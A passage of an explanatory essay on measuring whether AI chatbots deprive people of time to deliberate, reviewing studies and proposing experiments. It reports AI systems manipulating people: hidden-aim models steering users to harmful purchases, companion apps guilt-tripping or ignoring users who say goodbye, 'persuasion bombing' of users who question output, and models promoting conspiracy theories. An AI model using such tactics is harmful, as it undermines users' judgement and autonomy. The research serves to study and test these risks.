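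Two of the three were about health, where the researchers did not count cues. The extra success there may not have come from manipulation. People who discussed health with the Gemini that had only a goal rated it less knowledgeable (2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32) and more repetitive, which may have made it less persuasive.

Some cues may also work while others backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on their environment. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

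These associations don't show what any cue caused, because the researchers did not assign cues at random. Gemini may have used fear mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped. The association for urgency could mislead in the same way, since a persuader has little reason to mention a deadline to someone who has already agreed.

Akbulut and colleagues do not report a significant association for urgency. It may have been too rare to include, since they analysed only cues with more than 100 observations, or it may have shown no clear pattern.

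Even a cue that just passed this threshold would be hard to assess. Suppose 100 of the roughly 2,400 policy conversations with Gemini contained a claimed deadline. About 44 of those people would have started on the opposite side, and the share of them who changed sides would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. That is as large as the gap between the cards and Gemini when it was given only a goal.

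Other features of the design limit what the experiment can show about lost time. Participants gave their final answers straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether a hurried decision would have lasted until the next morning. They also had to stay in the browser window, because a search would have revealed that the charities in the policy study did not exist. This kept everyone, including the people who read the cards, from checking facts elsewhere. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much a persuader gains by discouraging outside checks, such as Ruth ringing her brother.

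Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on eight qualities, such as how helpful, balanced and engaging it was. None of the questions was about whether they had had enough time to think.

Indian participants' results differed significantly from those of UK or US participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. A finding about urgency in one country might therefore not hold in another.

### What counts as false urgency

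DeepMind defines false urgency as pressuring someone to decide or act by "emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity". Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the deadline to be false. If a model keeps reminding a voter that registration closes on Friday, the judge could label this false urgency even if that is the correct deadline. By contrast, EU consumer law's list of practices that are always unfair includes claims of limited time only when they are false.

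The count may therefore include both honest warnings and made-up ones. A stricter definition would be hard to apply, because a judge that sees only the transcript often can't tell whether a deadline is real.

The definition also covers only part of what Ruth's salesman did. It covers his claim that the price would go up that night, but none of the eight cues covers his speed or the locking order form.

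His remark that relatives always find a reason to put things off is closest to a different cue, doubt in one's environment, which includes questioning the information a person gets from the people around them. Replies that discourage someone from asking a friend may therefore get the same label as attacks on the news media and other institutions. This cue was one of two associated with more belief change, but nobody has separated the remarks about friends from the rest.

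### How reliable is the judge?

Akbulut and colleagues tested the judge on clear examples labelled by outside experts. Its labels were correct 94.8% of the time. Of the cues it reported, 92.8% were present, and it found 93.8% of all the cues present.

A harder test used only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, up to 100 for each cue, so it left out the obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge's accuracy against their labels was only 57.3%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

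The judge's errors may be only part of the problem. Experts relabelled a small sample of the hard cases, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the other human labellers. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable concept of the cues than untrained people have. But 0.15 is poor agreement, so there is no dependable standard for assessing the judge on hard cases.

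All these figures combine the eight cues, and false alarms distort the results most for rare cues. Suppose 1% of replies contain a claimed deadline. If the judge flags all of them but also wrongly flags another 1% of replies, half of its urgency labels will be wrong.

The judge's actual rate of false alarms is uncertain. The researchers also generated conversations between Gemini and a simulated participant, including some where Gemini's only task was to help the participant decide. The judge flagged at least one of the eight cues in 1.9% of Gemini's replies in those conversations, so it rarely raises false alarms over ordinary advice, though it may do so more often over forceful but honest arguments.

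Gemini also used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real people. With simulated participants, 64.5% of its replies contained a cue when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal, both more than double the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how simulated and real people behave in conversation. Results from benchmarks that use only simulated people may therefore not show how often a model manipulates real ones.

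### Urgency as a choice of tactic

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI could choose from a list of tactics that included urgency. The researchers asked 233 people to imagine either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or facing an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked to an AI for at least ten turns and rated them again.

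There were three versions of the AI, all based on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim and earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and points, and was also given the list of tactics.

| Version of the AI | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
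|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives somewhat different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the version with only a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

The list of tactics did not significantly change these rates. Similarly, DeepMind found that telling Gemini to manipulate often had little effect beyond that of giving it a goal. A hidden aim may be enough because a model can pursue it mostly by choosing which facts to mention.

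The AI with the list rarely used urgency, which appeared in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. Its most common tactic was making people feel good, at 29.8% and 45.8% respectively. The tenfold difference in urgency suggests that a count from policy debates may understate how often a model would hurry a customer.

These results don't show that urgency is ineffective. The percentages imply about 114 conversations about purchases with this version of the AI. At ten replies each, it would have used urgency in only about 34 replies, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Sabour and colleagues also report tactics only for the version that had the list, so the version without it may have used urgency just as often.

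People also couldn't say "I'll think about it" and leave right away, because the conversation had to last at least ten turns. DeepMind's experiment required at least five. In both experiments, people had to keep talking until they reached the minimum, whether or not the persuader tried to stop them from leaving.

### Benchmarks without human participants

Other researchers test models without recruiting people, which is much cheaper. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. A GPT-4o judge then scored each four-turn conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, using both the model's replies and its private reasoning.

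False Urgency is one of the strategies, and the benchmark describes it as depriving users of the time to reflect and cross-check. This description captures the harm better than DeepMind's definition because it includes what the person loses. False Urgency scored below 1 on average, while the three most common strategies, including a form of flattery, averaged above 3.

Yue and colleagues also scored the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept its independent judgement, from 0 to 1. Resistance was lower when False Urgency scored higher (correlation −0.592). But it fell by only about 0.04 for each extra point of False Urgency, compared with about 0.13 for each extra point of invoking false authority.

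The correlation is weak evidence that urgency lowers people's resistance. Yue and colleagues calculated it from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario. The total manipulation score correlated even more strongly with resistance (−0.89), so models that used more urgency may have lowered resistance mainly through other strategies.

A simulated user also cannot run out of time, however long the messages are, so its replies could show an effect of being told "you must decide tonight" but not of having too little time to read.

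Some of the deadlines in this benchmark may be genuine. Yue and colleagues used another model to write most of the scenarios, and told it to give each shopping scenario at least one limit that the user could not break, such as a time limit. If the scenario says that a user needs a laptop by Monday, an assistant that mentions Monday is being helpful.

The benchmark results do little to predict how newer models will behave. Four of the five models with the highest general ability also had the highest manipulation scores, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, did not. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training can keep manipulation from increasing with ability.

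Older benchmarks don't measure urgency. The six categories in *DarkBench* (2025) are brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphism, harmful content and "sneaking". User retention comes closest to discouraging a pause, but it covers behavior such as encouraging someone to treat the chatbot as a friend. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the benchmark tests single replies, so it can't show what a model does when someone asks for time and then asks again. According to Yue and colleagues, the *DarkPatterns-LLM* dataset (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) also judges outputs outside a continuing conversation.

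### Which tests record pace

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) studies negotiations with a real time limit for reaching a deal, but the negotiators on both sides are AI agents. Some agents learned the limit only at the start, some saw the remaining time at every turn, and some were reminded at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency.

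The agents with the reminder reached the most deals, followed by those with the countdown. The reminder contained no information about the time left, so the agents responded more to urgent wording than to the clock. If simulated users behave the same way, a benchmark that relies on them could exaggerate the effect of claimed deadlines and miss the effect of pace.

| Test | Who talks to the AI | Nearest measure of time pressure | Is pace a measure? |
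|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | People | Replies with false urgency or scarcity | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | People | Replies that use urgency | No |
| Yue and colleagues | Simulated users | Score for False Urgency | No |
| *DarkBench* | Nobody (single prompts) | User retention | No |
| *Real-Time Deadlines* | Other AI agents | Countdown or urgent reminder | Yes |

Neither of the tests with human participants measures the speed or length of the AI's replies. The experiment that held an AI to the pace of human debaters controlled both, but it did not study claimed deadlines.

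Suppose one model claims a deadline in 2% of its replies and writes 60 words at a time, while another never mentions a deadline and writes 300 words in under a second. An evaluator who compared the models by counting urgency cues would consider the second safer, although it may leave people much less time to weigh each argument.

### When people say goodbye

In all these tests, researchers wrote the model's instructions or the scenario. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) instead examined companion apps that people already use, such as Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner.

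The researchers had a GPT model write the user's side of a conversation. After the companion's fourth reply, they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the answer. They collected 200 answers from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

Some companions offered a reason to stay, a tactic the researchers call fear of missing out. Others implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, or pressed the user to answer questions. Some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

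Of the evidence on deployed systems, this study comes closest to showing an AI opposing a user's pause. The researchers didn't tell the apps to manipulate the simulated user. The user said goodbye at a fixed point, so the researchers could compare how each app responded. An LLM judge using DeepMind's list would probably catch the appeals to guilt, but the list has no label for ignoring a goodbye.

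However, the companion is trying to prolong the conversation, and a user who logs off for the night may have no decision to make. The same reply would be more serious if the user had said, "I want to sleep on it before I pay for a year's subscription." An app that responds to ordinary goodbyes with guilt might well do the same in that situation, but a test would have to include it to show this.

Ignoring a goodbye is also ambiguous as evidence of pressure. A chatbot playing a character may continue the story because it has failed to detect that the user wants to stop. The effect on the user could be the same as if it were pressuring her to stay, since she still has to say goodbye twice.

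Lachman (2026) points out in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that conversations with chatbots are private and that nobody else sees a message written for one person. Regulators can check a shop's countdown timer by visiting its website, but to find out what a chatbot says when customers hesitate, they would need to access its logs or pose as customers many times.

### When people question an answer

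MIT's *Validating LLM Output?* describes research in which generative AI increased the rhetorical pressure on users who questioned its output. The article calls this "persuasion bombing".

Questioning a claim is part of deliberation, so this response could leave people worse off for deliberating. The AI that out-argued champion debaters made about six checkable claims in each reply. A person who questions one claim and receives six new ones has more to check than before she asked, and questioning another puts her further behind.

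But a longer and firmer reply isn't always pressure. If Ruth asked a good heating engineer why she should believe that a new boiler would cut her gas use by a fifth, he would probably give her more evidence too. Counting words or claims would not distinguish him from the salesman, but checking whether he answers her question and backs down if she finds a mistake would. An evaluator could plant an error in the AI's material, have people question the error, and record whether the AI admits it or argues harder.

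### What developers test for

Some developers now treat manipulation as a risk to assess before release. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. DeepMind uses the level to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. It bases its tests on the methods of Akbulut and colleagues, and ran them on Gemini 3 Pro.

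This kind of threshold is meant for deliberate misuse and severe harm. A boiler company's chatbot with a sales target would be closer to the condition in which Gemini had only a goal. In most of DeepMind's comparisons, giving Gemini only a goal was about as effective as explicitly telling it to manipulate, so ordinary commercial use deserves testing too. King cautions that laboratory behaviour does not necessarily predict what happens in the real world.

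Akbulut and colleagues also cite public documents in which Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to harmful manipulation or related concepts. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to assess manipulation, but neither it nor DeepMind's threshold sets a standard for pace.

DeepMind plans to extend its research to audio, video, images and AI agents. Pace would be harder to ignore in speech, since a listener can't reread a sentence. Yue and colleagues expect that AI systems could also convey false urgency through tone of voice, which a text benchmark can't detect.

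Agents could shorten deliberation without urgent language. Lachman imagines a chatbot that has noticed a user is sleeping poorly. It recommends a new medication, mentions that she would pay only $15 with her insurance, and offers to book an appointment for 2 p.m. the next day, when it can see she is free. An LLM judge would find no deadline in the message. But the user can book the appointment with a single word as soon as she hears of the drug, before she has looked it up or asked anyone she knows.

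## How a test could separate pace from content

To measure the effect of pace, an evaluator has to change how much time people get and leave everything else alone.

An evaluator could separate pace from content in four steps: replay the same messages at different speeds, vary the delay before a reply separately from the reply's length, keep people busy during some of the delays, and vary what people hear about a deadline separately from the time they really have. Researchers have tried parts of this design, but the whole is a proposal.

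### The same words at two speeds

Suppose the boiler firm replaces its salesman with a chatbot. The evaluator picks six 60-word messages that the chatbot has sent to customers and shows them word for word to new participants. At 240 words per minute, each message takes 15 seconds to read. Half the participants, chosen at random, get a new message every 15 seconds, and the others get one every 60 seconds. Everyone rates the offer from 0 to 100 before the first message and after the last. Both groups read the same words, so only pace or chance can explain a difference in how much their ratings change.

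The slow group takes six minutes and the fast group a minute and a half, so the slow readers also have longer to forget the first message. To help account for this, a third group could read the messages quickly and then wait four and a half minutes before giving a rating. They would have as much extra time as the slow group, but all of it at the end. If they recognise weak arguments as well as the slow group does, a pause before signing would protect a customer about as well as a slower conversation. If they do worse, people probably need the extra time while each claim is fresh, and a cooling-off period would come too late.

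A scripted chatbot can't answer Ruth's questions about her gas bill. Ignoring a question may also make it seem evasive, which could hide or exaggerate an effect of pace. The evaluator could reduce this problem by preparing answers to the twenty most common questions and having software pick the closest one.

An evaluator could also run live conversations in which software delays each reply by a random time unknown to the model. These conversations feel natural, but their content is comparable only up to the first reply, because a customer who has had a minute to think may ask a sharper question and get a more useful answer. That benefit is part of the effect of having time, so the live version measures the total effect of pace, while the script measures its effect on someone who only reads. The evaluator needs the script to learn how pace works, and the live version as well to learn how much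 it matters to customers.

### Three quantities to estimate

Let *Y* be how far a person moves towards the position that the messages favour, and let *Ȳ* be the average for a group. For a given set of messages *m*, the pace effect at fixed content is:

*P*(*m*) = *Ȳ*(fast, *m*) − *Ȳ*(slow, *m*)

The evaluator also needs strong and weak versions of the case for each product or policy. Discernment at a given pace is the difference in how far they move people:

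*D*(pace) = *Ȳ*(pace, strong) − *Ȳ*(pace, weak)

The interaction between pace and argument quality is the change in discernment when people have less time:

*I* = *D*(fast) − *D*(slow) = *P*(strong) − *P*(weak)

A positive *P* means that hurry wins more agreement, and a negative *I* means that it makes people worse at telling a good case from a bad one. Either can occur without the other. If one persuader's hurry adds 12 points to the weak case and takes 12 from the strong one, as in the invented figures used earlier, *P* averages 0 while *I* is −24. If another persuader's fast speech only makes her sound competent, and adds 8 points for both cases, *P* is 8 and *I* is 0. An evaluator who reported only the average *P* would pass the first persuader and fail the second, although only the first made people worse at telling the cases apart.

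### Crossing delay with length

The replayed messages show whether pace matters for a fixed text, but not how much of a fast AI's advantage comes from pace and how much from the extra content in a long reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to a debater's pace, they compared 294 words at once with about 55 words after 92 seconds. Adding the two missing combinations, 294 words after 92 seconds and about 55 words at once, would give four groups. The expected results for the two new groups differ depending on which of the two main explanations is right.

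The AI's effect was 13.9 points without the constraint, which implies about 9.7 with it. The reading speed and claim counts used earlier give each group a rough number of seconds per claim. The last column assumes that persuasion falls evenly with the logarithm of that number, on a line through the two results that exist:

| Reply | Seconds per claim | Effect if only the number of claims matters | Effect if only time per claim matters |
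|---|---|---|---|
| 294 words at once | 12 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 294 words after 92 seconds | 27 | 13.9 | 11.6 |
| 55 words at once | 7 | 9.7 | 15.4 |
| 55 words after 92 seconds | 53 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The long delayed reply should beat the short instant one by about 4 points if persuasion depends on how much people learn, and lose by about 4 if it depends on how little time they have for each claim. Both probably matter, and the last column is only a guess because nobody has measured what happens at 7 seconds per claim. But since the two explanations predict opposite results, even a fairly rough experiment could favour one of them.

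In this design, the delay measures pace and the length measures content, because a longer reply makes more claims. It also looks longer, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. A fifth group could test the effect of length alone by reading 294 words that contain only the claims from the short version, though the padding may make the writer seem dull.

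### Time to think or only time to wait

A delay can change people's opinions even if they think of nothing new during it. Tan and colleagues found that a delay can make an AI seem more thoughtful, and a long delay may annoy people. To isolate the effect of thinking, the evaluator needs to compare delays that let people think with delays of the same length that don't.

A researcher could divide people into four groups that receive the same messages. The first group gets them without delay, and the other three wait 60 seconds before each one. During the wait, the second group has nothing to do, the third watches for a particular digit in a stream of numbers, and the fourth lists reasons for and against the offer. These three groups all see the same sign that the chatbot is writing, so they have the same reason to think it is taking care.

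| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Digit task against no delay | Waiting, plus any harm the task does to memory |
| Idle delay against digit task | The chance to think |
| Listing reasons against idle delay | Thinking that people could have done but didn't |

One group lists reasons during the delay because people left idle may not use the time to think. If people do no better after an idle delay than after the digit task, thinking may not help, or they may have spent the delay looking at their phones. If listing reasons does help them, the problem is how people use the time, and a chatbot that simply waits would do little to protect them.

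The digit task might also make people forget the message. The evaluator can check for this by asking everyone afterwards to recall the chatbot's claims. If the busy group remembers as many claims as the idle group but is worse at telling strong offers from weak ones, forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

### Claimed and real deadlines

Delays change how much time people have, but a deadline also changes how much they think they have. To separate these effects, the evaluator can vary what the chatbot says independently of what the order form does:

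| | Customer can take as long as she likes | Form asks for a final choice after three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot mentions no deadline | Starting point for comparison | Lost time without warning |
| Chatbot says she has three minutes | False deadline | True deadline |

Comparing the two groups with unlimited time gives the effect of believing in a deadline. Comparing the two groups told nothing about a deadline gives the effect of unexpectedly losing time. People who lose time without warning can't speed up, so this effect may differ from that of a limit they knew about.

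The form should prompt customers to choose when the time runs out. If it closed instead, slow customers would count as refusals, as they did in Sugden and colleagues' shortest tasks. The evaluator should also count everyone in their assigned group, including people who ignore the question, to avoid the selection bias that spoiled the cooperation studies.

The claimed deadline still gives people a reason to buy. One way to hold that reason constant is to tell everyone that the price will rise by £200, but tell some people it will rise in three minutes and others that it will rise next Friday. Missing the deadline would cost both groups the same amount, so only the time they have to decide differs.

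A near deadline also leaves people less time to compare prices, so the evaluator could give everyone a link to an independent price guide that takes thirty seconds to read. Even people with only three minutes to decide would have time to use it. If they open it less often than people with a later deadline, the more likely explanation is that they felt they didn't have time.

### How many people the test needs

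Suppose delay accounts for half of the 4.2 points that the AI lost when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, so the pace effect is about 2 points. Suppose too that individual movements have a standard deviation of 20 points. This is plausible because the confidence intervals in the largest conspiracy-theory experiment discussed below imply standard deviations of roughly 17 and 24 points, if its two groups were about the same size.

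The usual standard is a two-sided test at 5%, which gives a false alarm in one study out of twenty when there is no effect, with 80% power, which means detecting a real effect of the expected size in four studies out of five. In a design with two paces and two levels of argument quality, the number of people needed in each of the four cells is:

- for the average pace effect, *n* = *σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²
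- for the interaction, *n* = 4*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

*σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the effect to detect. If *σ* is 20 and *δ* is 2, detecting the average pace effect requires 400 × 7.84 / 4 = 784 people per cell, or 3,136 in all. Detecting an interaction of the same size requires 3,136 per cell, or 12,544 in all.

Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average pace effect takes four times as many people. The average pace effect compares two cells with the other two, so each side of the comparison has twice as many people as a single cell. The interaction subtracts one difference between cells from another, so its standard error is twice as large, and halving a standard error takes four times the sample.

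This is a problem because the interaction is the better sign of lost deliberation. An evaluator with 3,136 participants could detect an interaction of 4 points, which may be realistic. Guyer and colleagues' pooled results imply that speeding up a voice by 25% reduces listeners' discernment by very roughly 4 points on a 100-point scale. But their listeners couldn't reread anything, so the effect in text may be smaller.

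Recruiting more people doesn't help if they all read the same two scripts. One weak argument may happen to fail when people read it quickly, for reasons that have nothing to do with weakness in general. The evaluator therefore needs many sets of messages on many topics. Her analysis could adapt the model that Hackenburg and colleagues used, written here in the shorthand of statistical software:

after ~ before + topic + pace × quality + attempt + (1 | message set) + (1 | person)

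This model predicts a person's final rating from her first one, the topic, the pace, the quality of the arguments, and how many conversations she has already had. The terms in brackets account for some messages being more convincing than others and some people being easier to persuade. The coefficient on the product of pace and quality estimates *I*. The evaluator should also let the effect of pace differ between message sets, or the result will look more certain than it is.

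It is safer to keep each person at one pace, even though testing the same people at several paces would require fewer recruits. Hurrying can become a habit, as it did in the experiment with sick aliens, so someone who has been through a fast conversation may still hurry in a slow one.

### Outcomes with a right answer

The design so far measures opinions about an offer, and the evaluator decides which arguments are strong by testing them beforehand. Questions with known answers give a firmer standard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only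 that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

People talking to Claude answered correctly about 69% of the time on average across honest and dishonest advice, almost the same as people working alone. That average alone would suggest that Claude had no influence, so a pace test needs separate results for each kind of advice.

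Claude's honest advice produced a gain of 12.2 points and its dishonest advice a loss of 15.1, so discernment (*D*) was −2.9, not significantly different from zero. But people working alone were wrong on only 29.8% of questions, which left honest advice much less room to help than dishonest advice had to hurt. When Liu and colleagues dropped twelve questions that more than 90% of people could answer unaided, the gain rose to 15.3 points and the loss fell to 10.9, making *D* +4.4. Because *D* depends heavily on the choice of questions, the change in *D* between a fast and a slow pace is more reliable than its level, provided both groups get the same questions, ideally ones that about half of people answer correctly alone.

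People care little about quiz answers, so the evaluator should also test beliefs that matter to them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

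| Version of GPT-4o | Movement when it argued against the theory | Movement when it argued for the theory | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Discernment was close to zero until the researchers told the model to be accurate. It then rose because the model made fewer false claims and, in 14.8% of the conversations where it had instructions to promote a theory, didn't promote it. Nothing suggests that its listeners had become more careful. If an evaluator let a model write new replies at each pace, the arguments could change too, and the evaluator could mistake the effect of those changes for a change in how carefully people judged them. This is another reason to replay a fixed set of replies.

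Costello and colleagues suggest that false claims work as well as true ones because people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". They didn't vary pace, so they can't say whether people lack the time to check or a way to check. A replay could test this by giving people a minute per message and a search engine. If that doesn't raise *D*, hurry isn't the main reason people accept falsehoods.

The evaluator should judge the position a model defends as well as its individual statements. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed and 11.5 with the standard model. The model had selected true facts that made the theory seem more likely. A reader can check these facts, find them all correct and still reach a false conclusion, so extra time may help less against this kind of persuasion than against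 invented evidence.

### Asking again later

If Ruth signs in a hurry, her opinion of the boiler the next morning matters more than her rating when she signs. A second measurement can show whether hurried decisions last, but it will have to detect smaller effects. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again an average of ten months after their conversations. The AI had moved them 12.9 points, of which only 1.9 remained. Human persuaders had moved people 7.3 points, and the 0.4 that remained could be due to chance.

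A pace effect of 2 points that shrank in the same proportion would fall to about 0.3 points. Detecting it would take about 40,000 people per cell, and no evaluator is likely to recruit that many. A better test would ask people again after a day and after a week, and let them reverse their choice without penalty. If hurried buyers reverse their choices more often than unhurried ones, the evaluator can use the extra reversals to estimate how many decisions the lack of time changed. The estimate will be too low if some people never think about the offer again.

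### Why people's own accounts are not enough

Asking people whether they had felt rushed and whether it had influenced them would be much easier. But *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study published in October 2026 by three Anthropic researchers, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives reason to doubt the answers to the second question. In the study, 50 professionals who specialise in working out cause and effect from data analysed a farm advice programme for an imaginary cooperative, using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a coding agent. They had to make four choices between defensible methods, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option Claude would favour, and Claude then made the best honest case for it.

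The analysts chose Claude's option 86% of the time, when 50% would mean that it had no influence. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned Claude at all. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than Claude's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness alone doesn't explain this. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but nobody suspected the coin toss.

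People asked why they chose a method will naturally talk about the method, so failing to mention Claude isn't the same as denying its influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment with a clearer denial, in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but the students admitted this and the agents largely denied it.

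Ratings of the persuader are no better a guide. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were hardly more likely to think the persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The quiz takers who talked to Claude were no more accurate overall than people working alone, but they were more confident in their answers (78.9% on average, compared with 66.5%).

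The evaluator should still ask customers whether they felt hurried, because their answers help show whether they could have noticed the pressure and resisted it. But only the comparison between randomly assigned groups can show what effect the pace had.

### Useful speed and small effects

A test should not penalise every fast reply, because people who want a boiler quotation or help with a spreadsheet usually want it quickly. In the Anthropic study, analyses made with the agent were faster and less often seriously flawed than those made without AI (a median of 65 minutes and 6%, compared with 90 minutes and 55%), according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). How the researchers formed the group without AI is unclear, so Claude may not account for the whole difference.

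The design measures lost discernment, not speed. If a fast chatbot makes people more accurate when it is right and no less accurate when it is wrong, its speed has not harmed their judgment. Giving people a button that slows the conversation down would also be informative, because a fast pace they choose is easier to defend than one they can't change.

Pace may matter little compared with what the AI chooses to say. The Anthropic study supports this view, because its participants had about an hour and still followed their agent, which was honest. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*). However, the study had only one task with artificial data, and its agent was instructed to take sides. The coin tosses also had no significant direct effect on the final recommendation.

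A good test should therefore be able to show either that pace has an effect or that it has almost none. A result that is merely "not significant" doesn't show that the effect is close to zero. To estimate the average pace effect to within 1 point, with the same standard deviation of 20, the evaluator needs about 1,540 people per cell. If the whole confidence interval then lay between −1 and 1, developers could reasonably concentrate on accuracy and one-sided arguments, at least for the kind of conversations she tested. Estimating the interaction that precisely would take a larger sample.

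### When a user asks for time

The experiments so far measure efficacy. Propensity is how often a model denies people time when nobody has told it to, and evaluators can measure it mostly with simulated users. Software never feels hurried, but this doesn't affect the test because it scores what the model writes, not how the user reacts.

In each conversation, the simulated user shows some interest and then asks for time or a second opinion. The evaluator has written the scenario, so she knows the true deadline and, unlike DeepMind's judge, can tell an honest warning from an invented one. Suppose the user says that she wants her brother to see the quotation first. These invented replies show how the scoring would work:

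| Score | If the price holds for thirty days | If the price really rises on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Granting | "Of course. The quotation is valid for thirty days." | "Good idea. The price goes up on Friday, so try to reach him before then." |
| Ignoring | "It also comes with a ten-year guarantee." | "It also comes with a ten-year guarantee." |
| Opposing | "This price ends tonight, and you don't need his permission." | "He may not ring back by Friday, so let's finish this now." |

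The honest warning about Friday counts as granting, because it helps the user plan her time. The opposing reply about Friday contains no false statement, but it uses the deadline to discourage a phone call that she has time to make. The evaluator should therefore record separately whether the reply misstates the deadline. The evaluator can take other signs of opposition from the *Odorizzi* judgment, such as saying that there is no time to consult a lawyer.

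If the model ignores or opposes the request for time, the user asks again, up to three times. A model that agrees at the second request is less worrying than one that never does. The evaluator should repeat the test with a neutral assistant, one with a sales target, and one with both a sales target and an instruction to respect requests for time. The last version shows whether that instruction is enough to fix the problem. The evaluator should also record the length and timing of every reply, since a model can agree to a pause and then keep sending long arguments.

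The main result is the share of requests that the model opposes. If the true share is about 5%, 460 independent conversations will estimate it to within 2 percentage points. If the model opposes none of 300 requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Running ten scenarios 46 times each would give a less precise estimate than running 460 different ones, because a model tends to answer the same scenario in similar ways. LLM judges are unreliable on hard cases, so people should label a random sample of replies, including some that the judge scored as granting the request.

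A simulated user may ask for time in ways that real people don't, and a model may treat simulated users differently from real ones, as Gemini did in DeepMind's tests. The evaluator should take the wording of the requests from real conversations and check some of the results with human participants.

An evaluator could also use human participants to measure how opposing a request for time affects purchases. She could give them a button marked "Let me think about it" and, only after someone presses it, randomly choose whether the reply grants, ignores or opposes the request. The three groups start out alike because everyone in them has asked for time. If she instead compared people who pressed the button with people who didn't, the difference would mostly reflect that doubtful customers buy less.

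Evaluators can then combine propensity and efficacy. Suppose 20% of customers ask for time, the model opposes 5% of those requests, and opposition makes a customer 10 percentage points more likely to sign. Multiplying the three gives 0.1 percentage points, or one extra sale per thousand conversations. Few firms would notice an effect that small, but a chatbot with a million customers would have made a thousand extra sales by opposing requests for time.

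### Ethics and ordinary life

Participants can't know in advance that a deadline is false, or the experiment won't work. They can agree to a study in which some information may be misleading, as long as the evaluator corrects it afterwards. Costello and colleagues did this with a second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims in the first. In their first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it started. A correction after a false deadline should also let people change any choice that cost them money.

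Correcting participants right after the conversation conflicts with measuring its effects later, because someone who has learned that the deadline was false is no longer a fair subject for a follow-up. The evaluator could wait a day after the conversation to correct a false belief about an imaginary boiler, but not one about a vaccine or an election.

The results could also help people manipulate others. Hackenburg and colleagues keep most of their transcripts private, partly because others could use transcripts labeled with persuasion outcomes to train more persuasive models. A dishonest seller could use a table of the reply speeds at which people stop objecting. The evaluator could publish the method and the size of the effect, but share the most effective scripts only with other researchers and regulators.

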